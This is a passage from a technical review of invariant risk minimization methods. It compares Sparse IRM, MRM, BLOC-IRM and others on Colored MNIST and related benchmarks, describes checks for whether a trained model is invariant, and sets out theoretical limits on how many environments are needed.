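As the network grows from 160 to 640 units, IRMv1 loses 26 percentage points, while Sparse IRM gains almost three. With 50,000 images and 640 units, Sparse IRM reaches 73.6 percent, within one point of the network trained without the spurious feature. In the same setting, a network with the same sparsity but no invariance penalty reaches only 23.5 percent, as expected from the regression.

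To test whether the learned representation still contains colour, Zhou and colleagues train a new two-layer network to predict each image's colour from it, using data in which colour and label are unrelated. The new network is right 89 percent of the time with IRMv1's representation, 83 percent with MRM's and 50 percent with Sparse IRM's, which is no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence that the colour is gone than test accuracy, which overcorrection can inflate.

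It is less clear that the budget explains the result. The theorem limits the number of features, but the experiments limit the number of weights, with a stated budget of half the total. A network with 640 hidden units has about 661,000 weights, so Sparse IRM keeps about 330,000. That is more than the 305,000 in the full network with 390 units, which reaches only 47.3 percent with IRMv1, so a shortage of weights can't be the whole explanation.

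The random masks may help even without the budget. In the published pseudocode, every probability starts at 1, so the first projection sets them all to about one half. At the starting temperature of 1, each weight is then multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. This resembles dropout and may make memorization harder, as random heads do in Bayesian IRM. A run with random masks but no budget would help separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues say their algorithm is not sensitive to $K$, but they report no accuracies for other budgets, so we can't tell from their experiments where a budget becomes too loose or too tight.

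They also test ResNet-18, an image network with more than ten million parameters, on Colored Object and CIFAR-MNIST. The next table gives test accuracy in percent. IRMv1, MRM and Sparse IRM all use the IRMv1 penalty.

| Method | Colored Object | CIFAR-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse ERM | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRMv1, full network | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| MRM | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 87.4 | 63.9 |
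| ERM, no spurious feature | 87.9 | 83.7 |

On Colored Object, Sparse IRM comes close to the ideal, although its accuracy falls to 80.3 percent with the REx penalty. On CIFAR-MNIST, it is 20 points short of the ideal. Zhou and colleagues claim in their abstract a gain of up to 29 percent over earlier methods. That figure matches Sparse IRM's lead over MRM on Colored Object, but its lead there over Bayesian IRM, the best competitor, is nine points.

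Independent evidence for Sparse IRM is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had to re-implement the method for their 2023 comparison because its official code was not public, which may explain some of the differences in results. In their Colored MNIST experiments, nearly all the methods lost accuracy above 390 hidden units, but Sparse IRM was among the three that held up best at 800 or more. Its average accuracy at the standard width was close to that of the other methods.

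### Pruning after training

*Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021), by Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues, introduces modular risk minimization (MRM). The method is based on the idea that a biased network can contain a smaller, unbiased one. MRM first trains the full network, then searches for a sparse subnetwork and trains that.

Training the full network before pruning it creates a risk that Sparse IRM tries to avoid. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the spurious and random features in their linear model outnumber the training examples, those features can fit the sample perfectly without any causes. The full network may then give the causes little or no weight, and pruning permanently removes them. The drop in MRM's accuracy at 640 units fits this explanation, as does its result on Colored Object, where it does worse than IRMv1 without pruning.

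*Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a more extreme failure on the MM-Dominoes dataset, where the spurious feature predicts every training label. The full network learned to ignore the part of the image containing the real feature, and the subnetworks that MRM found did no better than guessing. According to the paper, MRM works only when the spurious feature is imperfect, for example 90 percent predictive. Sparse training would not solve this case by itself, because a perfect spurious feature also satisfies the invariance constraint in training.

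### Starting with a compact model

A designer can also build a small model from the start. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) does this for maps of landmine risk in Colombia. The system divides the land into squares of 500 by 500 metres and uses 70 features, such as terrain, roads and past landmine events, to predict which squares contain mines. Only 1.6 percent of the squares in the main study region contain mines.

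RELand modifies TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and adds the IRMv1 penalty. It replaces TabNet's separate feature masks for each example and each stage of the network with one learned mask for the whole dataset, which takes about 5,100 parameters, and removes several other layers. The sparsemax function sets many of the mask's entries to exactly zero for each example, and RELand averages the results, with no fixed limit on the number of features. A feature drops out completely only if its entry is zero for every training example, so the average can be much less sparse than the individual masks.

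Dulce Rubio and colleagues tested the models on each of 15 municipalities after training on the other 14. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more mines with fewer false alarms, was 29.0 for RELand, 26.4 for TabNet and 31.7 for an ordinary small network with the IRMv1 penalty. The standard deviations across municipalities were above 20, so these differences are uncertain. The mask makes the model easier to interpret, but these results don't show that it improves accuracy over a small network with the same penalty.

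RELand is also weak evidence about the IRM problem itself because of how it defines the environments. A square is "easy" if its label agrees with the record of past landmine events within 500 metres, and "hard" if it disagrees. The record predicts the label perfectly in both environments, but in opposite directions, so an invariant predictor could not rely on it. Yet its share of feature importance rises from 5 percent with ERM to 11 percent with the IRMv1 penalty. Dulce Rubio and colleagues want the model to keep using the record where it predicts correctly. That is sensible for demining, but it means that RELand balances the two environments instead of enforcing invariance.

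### Selecting features in the last layer

Du and Banerjee return to selecting features rather than weights. They leave the representation's weights unmasked and make the head sparse with *iterative hard thresholding*. After each gradient step on the IRMv1 objective, the algorithm keeps a set number of the head's largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. It therefore sorts coefficients instead of searching over subsets of features. For linear regression, under further assumptions, they bound the distance between the resulting coefficients and the best invariant ones. Which features the algorithm keeps depends on their units, however, because rescaling a feature to smaller values makes its coefficient larger.

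Their comparison includes the random-mask method of Zhou and colleagues. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-MNIST and for a small network on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST. Training times are for CIFAR-MNIST.

| Method | CIFAR-MNIST | Extra training time over ERM | Ten-class Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | – | 28.3 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 0% | 58.9 |
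| IRMv1, random mask | 57.3 | 23% | 65.2 |
| IRMv1, hard thresholding | 62.4 | 4% | 63.0 |
| ERM, no spurious feature | 77.9 | – | 71.4 |

Hard thresholding is faster, but neither sparse method is more accurate on both datasets. On CIFAR-MNIST, both kept 88 percent of the weights they could remove, while the theorems require a far tighter limit. Thresholding also reduced the total size of the head's coefficients from 18.7 to 9.1, so the gain may come partly from smaller coefficients rather than from excluding spurious features. Zhou and colleagues reached 63.9 percent accuracy on this dataset with random masks and half the weights, compared with 57.3 percent here. Their tighter limit may explain the difference, but other settings differed too.

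A sparse head suits large pretrained models because it needs no change to how they were trained. Du and Banerjee present this as a main advantage, though the accuracies above come from much smaller networks. Leaving the pretraining unchanged also limits the method, because selecting outputs can't separate the cause from a spurious feature if the pretrained representation mixes them in every output.

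## Testing whether a trained model is invariant

None of the methods in the previous sections guarantees that a trained neural network satisfies the invariance constraint. Five steps help to find out whether it does:

1. Measure the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the head, using held-out data.
2. Freeze the representation, fit a new head in each environment, and compare the risks of these heads with that of a shared head.
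3. Measure accuracy in many test environments instead of one.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds.
5. Choose the training settings without looking at the test environments.

The last step needs planning before training starts, because nobody can undo a look at the test results.

### The gradient on held-out data

The gradient is zero at an optimal head, so a gradient clearly different from zero shows that the constraint fails. The test must use data the model was not trained on, because memorizing the training labels also drives the gradient on them to zero.

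Sampling noise keeps the measured gradient from being exactly zero, so its size is hard to interpret without a standard error. Take 1,000 held-out examples from each environment of the running regression. For the ERM predictor, the gradient for the coefficient on $X_2$ is 1.31 in environment 1 and −1.31 in environment 2, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.18, so the violation is obvious. For the invariant predictor, the expected gradient is zero in both environments, but the standard errors are 0.003 and 0.25, so a fixed threshold of 0.1 would wrongly reject it about 70 percent of the time.

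A nonzero gradient can also come from overconfidence alone. Suppose a Colored MNIST network uses only the digit but gives every prediction a score of magnitude 10. A quarter of its predictions are wrong, and the gradient with respect to a scalar head is about 2.5 in every environment. Scaling the scores down to 1.1 would make the gradient zero in every environment. No single scaling can do this for a network that uses only the colour, because its best scores have magnitude 1.4 at a colour-flip rate of 0.2 and 2.2 at a rate of 0.1.

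Checking that the gradient is near zero is a weaker test of invariance than refitting a full head. Shrinking the features makes the gradient smaller without changing any predictions, and a test with a scalar head passes some predictors that use the colour. Refitting avoids both problems.

### Refitting the head in each environment

This check follows the definition of the constraint. We freeze the representation and split the held-out data from each environment into two halves. On one half, we fit a shared head to all the environments together and a separate head to each environment. We then compare the risks of the shared and separate heads on the other half. If the representation is invariant, the separate heads have no real advantage.

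In the regression, a representation that keeps both inputs clearly fails the test. The shared head's risk exceeds that of the environment's own head by 0.41 in environment 1 and 0.09 in environment 2. When the representation keeps only $X_1$, both differences are zero.

Each separate head has less data to train on, which can hide a violation of invariance. With Gaussian features, fitting 390 coefficients by least squares to 1,000 examples adds about 64 percent of the noise variance to the error on new data. With 10,000 examples, it adds only 4 percent. Shuffling the environment labels and refitting is a useful control, since it gives the difference expected by chance.

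The check also loses power when the environments are similar. With the variances of 10 and 20 from the original IRM paper, the shared head's excess risks are only 0.009 and 0.005. Detecting them at two standard errors takes about 1,600 held-out examples in one environment and 3,300 in the other, even ignoring the error from fitting the heads. Yet the same predictor's risk rose to 30.0 in the earlier test with $X_2$ reversed.

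Arjovsky and colleagues checked for invariance on Colored MNIST by plotting the probability of a positive label against the model's output for each environment. If a model is invariant, these curves coincide. The IRMv1 model's curves were closer together than the ERM model's, but they still differed, particularly at extreme outputs.

Neither checking the gradient nor refitting the heads can detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every available environment. A constant representation can also pass both checks, so the risk needs to be measured as well.

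### Many test environments instead of one

Studies of Colored MNIST usually report accuracy at a single colour-flip rate, 0.9. This rewards overcorrection, because at that rate a rule that predicts the opposite of the label the colour indicated in training is right 90 percent of the time, while a rule that uses only the digit's shape is right at most 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead test at nineteen rates, from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the average accuracy and the accuracy gap.

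The change reverses the ranking of three methods trained on the full dataset at every step. At a rate of 0.9, the ensemble game is the most accurate and IRMv1 the least, with Fishr between them. Fishr penalizes differences in the variance of the gradients. At rates below 0.4, IRMv1 is the most accurate and the game the least. IRMv1 also has the best average of the three over all nineteen rates, and its accuracy gap is 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for the game.

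A short calculation explains what the nineteen rates measure. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, and $B$ its accuracy on the others. At a flip rate of $\beta$, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-\beta)A+\beta B,$$

which is a straight line in $\beta$. The average over the nineteen rates is therefore the accuracy at 0.5, where colour carries no information about the label, and the gap is $0.9\,|A-B|$. The game's figures fit a line that rises from about 61 percent at a rate of 0.05 to 70 percent at 0.95, which means that it uses the colour in reverse.

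Two well-separated rates would give the same information apart from sampling noise. Adding more rates tests the model's dependence on colour more precisely, but not its dependence on anything else. The average and the gap are both necessary, since ERM averages 49.2 percent with a gap of 90.7 points, while guessing averages 50 percent with no gap.

*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) also varies the relation between colour and label on a version of Colored MNIST, and reports how far each method falls short of the best possible accuracy in each of five test environments. This shortfall measures something different from invariance. In the original dataset, the best possible accuracy at a flip rate of 0.1 is 90 percent, so a perfect digit classifier would fall 15 points short.

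### Random seeds and the choice of settings

Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much of a difference between methods is due to chance. This matters for IRMv1, whose accuracy on Colored MNIST had a standard deviation of almost ten points over the ten runs in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. But repeated runs don't reveal the effect of choices that stay the same in every run. At a flip rate of 0.9, training with the IRMv1 penalty gave 67.5 percent accuracy in Lin and colleagues' experiments and 23 percent in Huh and Baidya's, whose penalty weight and other settings differed.

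Settings are hard to choose on Colored MNIST because models that rely on colour are more accurate in the training environments. Kamath and colleagues found that choosing a model by its performance in those environments would give one that does notably worse than the zero predictor in the test environment. Holding out one training environment for validation doesn't help, since colour predicts the label better than the digit does in each of them.

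Choosing settings with data from the test environment can raise a method's score, but it doesn't solve the problem in practice, when that data is unavailable. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports an experiment with a colour-flip rate of 0.05 in the training data and 0.95 in the test data. IB-IRM, which adds a penalty on the variance of the features to IRMv1, scores 5.0 percent when settings are chosen with training-environment data and 45.6 percent when they are chosen with test data. The paper's own method goes from 21.4 to 69.1 percent. IRMv1 scores 5.0 percent either way, as expected, because its constraint works by comparing training environments and here there is only one.

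Later studies also reused the original IRM settings, which depended on test results, as the first section explained. According to *Fishr* (2021), these settings came from a random search of 50 trials, which set the network width at 390 units and the penalty weight at about 91,000.

The IRM problem suggests a better rule, which is to choose the model with the lowest risk among those whose separate heads show no real advantage on held-out data. In the regression, this rule rejects ERM despite its low risk, and ranks $X_1$ alone above the zero predictor. The final evaluation needs data not used for selection, because some models will pass by luck if there are many candidates.

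### The main comparison on Colored MNIST

Zhang and colleagues ran the main direct comparison of these methods in 2023, testing ERM, seven existing IRM methods and their own BLOC-IRM on seven datasets, with ten trials each. The table gives the Colored MNIST results over the nineteen flip rates, with averages in percent and gaps in percentage points. Full-batch training uses all 50,000 images for each update, and small-batch training uses 1,024.

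| Method | Average, full batch | Gap, full batch | Average, small batches | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 1.3 |
| Ensemble game | 65.7 | 8.8 | 67.7 | 1.7 |
| REx | 67.4 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9 | 3.8 | 68.7 | 1.4 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7 | 3.7 | 68.8 | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 67.5 | 4.4 | 68.7 | 2.1 |
| BLOC-IRM | – | – | 69.5 | 1.0 |

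The reference, ERM on uncoloured images, averages 73.4 percent accuracy, 5.1 points more than IRMv1 with small batches. BLOC-IRM closes about 1.1 points of this gap. Switching IRMv1 from full to small batches raised its accuracy by 1.2 points without changing its objective, so batch size mattered as much as the more elaborate method.

The effect of batch size itself is less certain. Zhang and colleagues kept inherited settings for the full-batch runs but tuned the penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate for small batches. The full-batch runs also made only 500 updates in 500 passes through the data, while the small-batch runs made about 9,800 in 200 passes. The researchers don't state in the appendix which data they used for tuning, so the test environments may have influenced the settings they chose.

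They also tried three techniques for improving training with large batches. The best was sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. It raised the average over the seven existing methods from 67.0 to 67.6 percent, while small batches gave 68.4 percent.

BLOC-IRM leads the runner-up, Sparse IRM, by 0.7 points. The standard deviation over the ten trials is about 0.25 for both, so differences between seeds don't explain the lead. Other variation might explain it, because the paper gives Fishr's full-batch average as 67.9 percent in one table, 67.5 in another and 67.1 in a figure.

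BLOC-IRM's gap of 1.0 means that its accuracy differs by only about 1.2 points between images whose colour matches the label and images whose colour doesn't. The network trained on uncoloured images has a gap of 0.3 through chance alone. BLOC-IRM therefore seems to ignore the colour almost completely, yet its average accuracy is four points below that network's. The shortfall probably comes from recognizing the digits less well, which enforcing invariance more exactly would not fix.

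All the scores fell when Zhang and colleagues made the classes, digits or colours unequally common in the training data. IRMv1's average dropped to between 64.9 and 66.1 percent and the game's to about 62 percent. BLOC-IRM reached between 66.3 and 67.3 percent and usually kept its lead, although REx scored slightly higher when the classes were unequally common. Adding a third training environment with a flip rate of 0.15 to those with 0.1 and 0.2 did not improve the averages of IRMv1, the Bayesian method or BLOC-IRM.

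Wider networks don't help either. As the previous section mentioned, nearly all the methods lost accuracy above 390 hidden units. The Bayesian and sparse methods and BLOC-IRM were the three that held up best at 800 or more. This fits the purpose of the Bayesian and sparse methods, but BLOC-IRM's result is surprising because its design doesn't address network size.

### The other six datasets

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the other datasets. Colored Fashion MNIST, Colored Object and CIFAR-MNIST have artificial spurious features. CelebA is a collection of portraits in which the task is to detect a smile, and the researchers control how strongly hair colour correlates with smiling. PACS shows objects in four styles, from photographs to sketches, and VLCS combines four photograph collections.

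| Method | Colored Fashion MNIST | Colored Object | CIFAR-MNIST | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.8 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| IRMv1 | 68.8 | 64.4 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| IRMv0 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 60.1 | 72.4 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Ensemble game | 67.5 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| REx | 68.7 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 68.6 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
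| Sparse IRM | 68.3 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 64.1 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 70.2 |
| BLOC-IRM | 69.4 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 |

On data with artificial spurious features, every IRM method beats ERM by at least 17 points, and the differences among the IRM methods are much smaller. On the other three datasets, the advantage almost disappears. BLOC-IRM leads ERM by one point on CelebA and by less than half a point on VLCS and PACS, where most of the other methods do worse than ERM.

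Every IRM method has a larger accuracy gap on each of these three datasets than on those with artificial spurious features, while ERM's gap is much smaller on these three than on the artificial ones. On CelebA, the gap is 10.7 points for ERM and 8.8 for BLOC-IRM. On PACS, ERM has the smallest gap of any method, 14.3 points, compared with 14.7 for BLOC-IRM.

The VLCS and PACS scores are weak evidence about performance in new environments, because Zhang and colleagues train on three of the four domains and then average accuracy over held-out images from all four. Three quarters of each score is therefore ordinary accuracy in the training environments. If BLOC-IRM's whole advantage came from the new domain, its lead there would be about 1.5 points, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

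No independent group seems to have replicated the full comparison. The bilevel survey by Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues tests ERM, IRMv1, the game and BLOC-IRM again, but it comes from the same group. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* ran the game and IRMv1 separately, but with environments arriving in sequence, so its poor results for both don't settle how they rank in the usual setting.

### Calibration across environments

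*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* offers an independent comparison with a different measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

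An invariant model can be overconfident, but its accuracy at each level of confidence should be the same in every environment. The paper therefore measures invariance by the variance of the expected calibration error (ECE) across environments.

Equal ECEs do not prove invariance, however. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 60 percent confidence and half have 90 percent. In one environment, their accuracies are 50 and 90 percent, and in another they are 60 and 80 percent. The ECE is 5 points in both, although the accuracies differ at each confidence level. The original plot of label probabilities by environment would show the difference.

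On Colored MNIST, IRMv1, IB-IRM, Bayesian IRM and Pareto IRM had similar calibration on training and test data. ERM was worse calibrated on test data, and the game-based method was unstable. The researchers chose these models by test accuracy, because methods with higher test accuracy had lower training accuracy. A truly invariant model would have about the same accuracy on both.

On three other datasets, they stopped training early so that the methods would have similar test accuracy. One of these is Rotated MNIST, whose environments differ in the angle of the digits. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent and the variance of the ECE, in squared percentage points, over three seeds.

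| Method | Mean accuracy | Variance, Rotated MNIST | Variance, PACS | Variance, VLCS | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 1.9 | 45.8 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| Ensemble game | 76.7 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Pareto IRM | 75.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 33.5 | 17.0 |

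The paper concludes that IB-IRM is the most consistent, although the game's mean variance is slightly lower. IB-IRM ranks first on a related measure that puts equal numbers of predictions in each group, with 8.9 against 10.1 for the game.

The ranking is very different from the one on Colored MNIST. The game goes from one of the worst methods to one of the best, and IRMv1 has the highest variance, more than twice that of ERM. The estimates are also noisy, with ERM's variance on PACS reported as 19.9 ± 17.4. In addition, the researchers used test accuracy to set the stopping threshold, choosing it to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. These results don't support a general ranking, but they show that methods with similar accuracy can differ widely in how consistent their confidence is.

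### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 and 2024 comparisons used networks that are small and old by current standards, so their scores are dated. Newer tests mostly cover IRMv1, usually under the name IRM, rather than the more exact methods.

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) still uses Colored MNIST with a single test rate of 0.9. It lists accuracies of 66.8 percent for IRMv1, 69.8 for Bayesian IRM and 70.5 for the meta-learning method of Bae and colleagues. IRMv1 reaches 72.2 percent when the training flip rates are 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. But with equal amounts of data at each rate, colour matches the label half the time overall, so ERM would also gain little from using it.

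Much of the other recent evidence comes from DomainBed, a benchmark that collects datasets such as PACS and VLCS and standardizes how settings are chosen. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints the benchmark's early results. On PACS, ERM reaches 85.5 percent and IRMv1 reaches 83.5 percent. On VLCS, ERM reaches 77.5 percent and IRMv1 reaches 78.5 percent.

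*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tests on each domain in turn after training on the others, so it doesn't mix old and new domains as the 2023 study did. ERM and IRMv1 both average 62.2 percent on PACS. On VLCS, ERM gets 74.3 percent and IRMv1 gets 74.5. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in different styles, ERM gets 56.5 percent and IRMv1 gets 56.1. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained ResNet-18 on PACS, with photographs as the new domain, gives 95.1 percent for ERM and 95.2 for IRMv1.

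IRMv1 does worse in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which chooses settings using data from the training domains. With the larger ResNet-50, ERM averages 59.8 percent over four datasets and IRMv1 averages 52.2. The gap ranges from 2.7 points on PACS to 11 on DomainNet, a large collection of objects in several styles. Yoshida and Slavakis likewise note that IRMv1 and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ERM.

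Large pretrained models already score so high on some of these datasets that other methods have little room to improve. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, averages 98.6 percent on PACS. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) says that the huge web datasets used for pretraining may already contain the test domains, so high scores may overstate how well these models handle new domains.

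There is even less evidence for language models. Cheng et al. (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that researchers had not adapted IRM and related methods to text generation with LoRA, which fine-tunes a large model by training small added matrices. Nobody seems to have compared the game, BLOC-IRM, and the Bayesian and sparse methods head-to-head on current pretrained models either. The refitting check would take little compute on such models in classification tasks, since it needs only their frozen features and labelled data from several environments.

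## What an exact solution would still not guarantee

Even with unlimited data from every training environment, an exact solution to the constrained problem is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only in those environments, while users of IRM care about ones they have not seen. Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the worst risk over a large set of environments, which may change almost anything about the data as long as the average of $Y$ given its causes stays the same and the noise in $Y$ stays within a finite range.

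If a predictor is invariant across the whole set of environments, ordinary error bounds apply to it. But it is hard to know when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across the rest.

### Environments that exclude nothing

With a single training environment, every representation satisfies the constraint when paired with its own best head, so the constraint excludes none. In the running regression with only $s=4$, the exact IRM solution is therefore the same as ERM's, the least-squares predictor (0.20, 0.80). The predictor (1, 0) is also feasible and would do far better if $X_2$ reversed its sign, but it is not the solution because its training risk is higher.

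A second environment helps only if the spurious relation changes. Suppose the noise in $Y$ has variance 4 in both environments, but $X_1$ has variance 4 in one and 100 in the other. The best weight on $X_2$ depends only on the noise variances, so the least-squares solution is (0.20, 0.80) in both environments, and IRM again returns the ERM predictor even though the two datasets look very different.

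Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help either, since both parts follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues add that splitting by some variable can create real differences between the parts, but may also introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance we want to find.

### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over to new environments in a linear model. The label is a linear function of some hidden causes plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of the causes. Other hidden variables can depend on the causes and the noise in any way, and this dependence can change between environments. The $d$ inputs are linear mixtures of all these variables, and some linear map can recover the causes from them.

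Let the representation be a matrix of rank $r$, so that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they are diverse enough, then a head that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every environment of the model.

The diversity condition, called *linear general position*, applies to every linear predictor other than the correct one. The gradients of such a predictor's risk with respect to its input coefficients, one from each environment, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions. If a head is optimal in every environment, the representation matrix must map all these gradients to zero. But a matrix of rank $r$ maps only a space of $d-r$ dimensions to zero, which is too small to contain them, so no wrong predictor satisfies the constraint.

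With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs at least 20 environments, one of rank 5 needs at least eight, and one of full rank needs at least two. Representations that discard less information therefore need fewer environments. But Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't determine the rank of the IRM solution, so it doesn't guarantee how well that solution will perform.

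Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, almost any choice of input covariances satisfies the diversity condition. This is less reassuring when the environments differ in only one or two respects. In the running regression, only $s$ changes. For a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone with the wrong coefficient, the gradients from all the environments lie along one line, so the environments fail the condition for rank 1 however many there are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two of these environments are enough to exclude everything except (1, 0) and the zero predictor.

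### Counting environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues find an exact threshold for a classification model in which the label is 1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with the same distribution in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features are also Gaussian, but their mean, $\mu_e$ times the label, and their variance, $\sigma_e^2$, depend on the environment. The inputs are a linear function of all these features, which can be recovered from the inputs.

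With a linear representation and a linear head, the exact IRM solution uses only the invariant features if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than the number of spurious features $d_e$, except for some exceptional sets of environments. With three invariant and six spurious features, this requires at least seven environments. The condition of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least ten for a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features.

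The reason is a count of equations and unknowns. Let $p$ be the weights in a weighted sum of the spurious features. The best coefficient on this sum is proportional to $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so the sum satisfies the constraint if there is a number $c$ with

$$p\cdot\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e+1$ unknowns, the weights and $c$. If $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, there is always a solution with $c\neq 0$, and the sum then helps to predict the label. With $E=d_e+1$ environments, the only solution is generally $p=0$.

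In this example, two spurious features each have variance 1. Their means are 2 and 1 times the label in environment 1, and 1 and 2 times the label in environment 2. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3 times the label and variance 2 in both environments. The sum's best coefficient is 3 in both, so it satisfies the constraint. The single invariant feature has variance 1 and a mean equal to the label, and the two labels are equally common. The next table gives the accuracies, with a final column for a new environment in which both spurious means from environment 1 change sign.

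| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

The exact solution uses both. A third environment in which both means are twice the label would exclude the sum, because the sum's best coefficient there is 4.

This result concerns the original problem, not a relaxation. A more flexible head would not help, because the probability of the label given these features is exactly the same in both training environments. In the second row, a feasible predictor also beats the invariant one without using any invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the surviving combination predicts the label strongly enough. In their simulations with unit variances, this typically happened until the number of environments was close to the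 number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

The researchers tested the threshold by training with IRM on data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9 percent accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8 percent in familiar environments. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the spurious relation reversed. With seven, it did far better, nearly matching the invariant predictor. Occasionally six were enough, perhaps because only one bad solution remained and the optimizer did not find it. They had to tune the penalty weight and learning rate carefully to get these results.

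Image benchmarks offer few environments by this standard. On PACS, if one style is held out, the model is trained on the other three, which in the linear model are enough for at most two spurious features.

### A nearly invariant predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a non-linear representation, but they could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. They keep the same Gaussian features but let the inputs be any invertible function of them, and they construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere.

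The construction places a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features when a point's spurious features fall inside one of these balls, and outputs both kinds of features otherwise. The head has the coefficients that ERM would choose.

In high dimensions, almost all the training points fall inside the balls. With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14.1, fewer than four points in a million fall outside. The predictor therefore matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data. In a new environment whose mean is far from all the balls, nearly every point falls outside, and the predictor matches ERM. If the new mean also reverses the training relation strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97 percent.

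An exact reversal of a single training environment would not cause this failure. Each label has its own ball, so the reversed points would fall inside the balls again and the predictor would ignore the spurious features. The new environment has to differ in distance as well as direction.

Only one part of the theorem concerns the IRM objective, and it covers only the penalty form, IRMv0. As the fraction of points outside the balls shrinks, the bound on the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that fraction, while the gain in training risk shrinks only in proportion to it. For any finite penalty weight, this predictor can therefore score better than the invariant one if the dimension is high enough. It would generally violate the exact constraint, because its gradient is tiny but not zero. The other parts of the theorem describe how the predictor behaves, regardless of the objective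 used to select it.

### An exactly invariant shortcut

The original problem itself can also fail when the representation is non-linear, and one spurious feature is enough to show this. Let the feature $z$ have variance 1, with a mean equal to the label in environment 1 and to twice the label in environment 2. A linear representation can't use $z$, because the best coefficient on $z$ is 2 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. This agrees with the linear theorem, which predicts that two environments are enough to exclude one spurious feature.

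Now suppose a non-linear representation outputs the sign of $z$ when $z$ is between −3 and 3, and the opposite sign otherwise. This output matches the label 81.9 percent of the time in both environments, because in environment 2 $z$ predicts the label more reliably near zero but falls outside the range from −3 to 3 more often. Moving the cutoffs from ±3 to about ±3.0002 makes the two accuracies exactly equal, so the feature satisfies the constraint even with an unrestricted head. In a new environment where the mean of $z$ is four times the label, the feature's accuracy falls to 15.9 percent.

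If the feature $z$ is independent of any genuinely invariant features given the label, adding it to them keeps the constraint satisfied and lowers the training risk. The invariant predictor is then no longer the exact solution.

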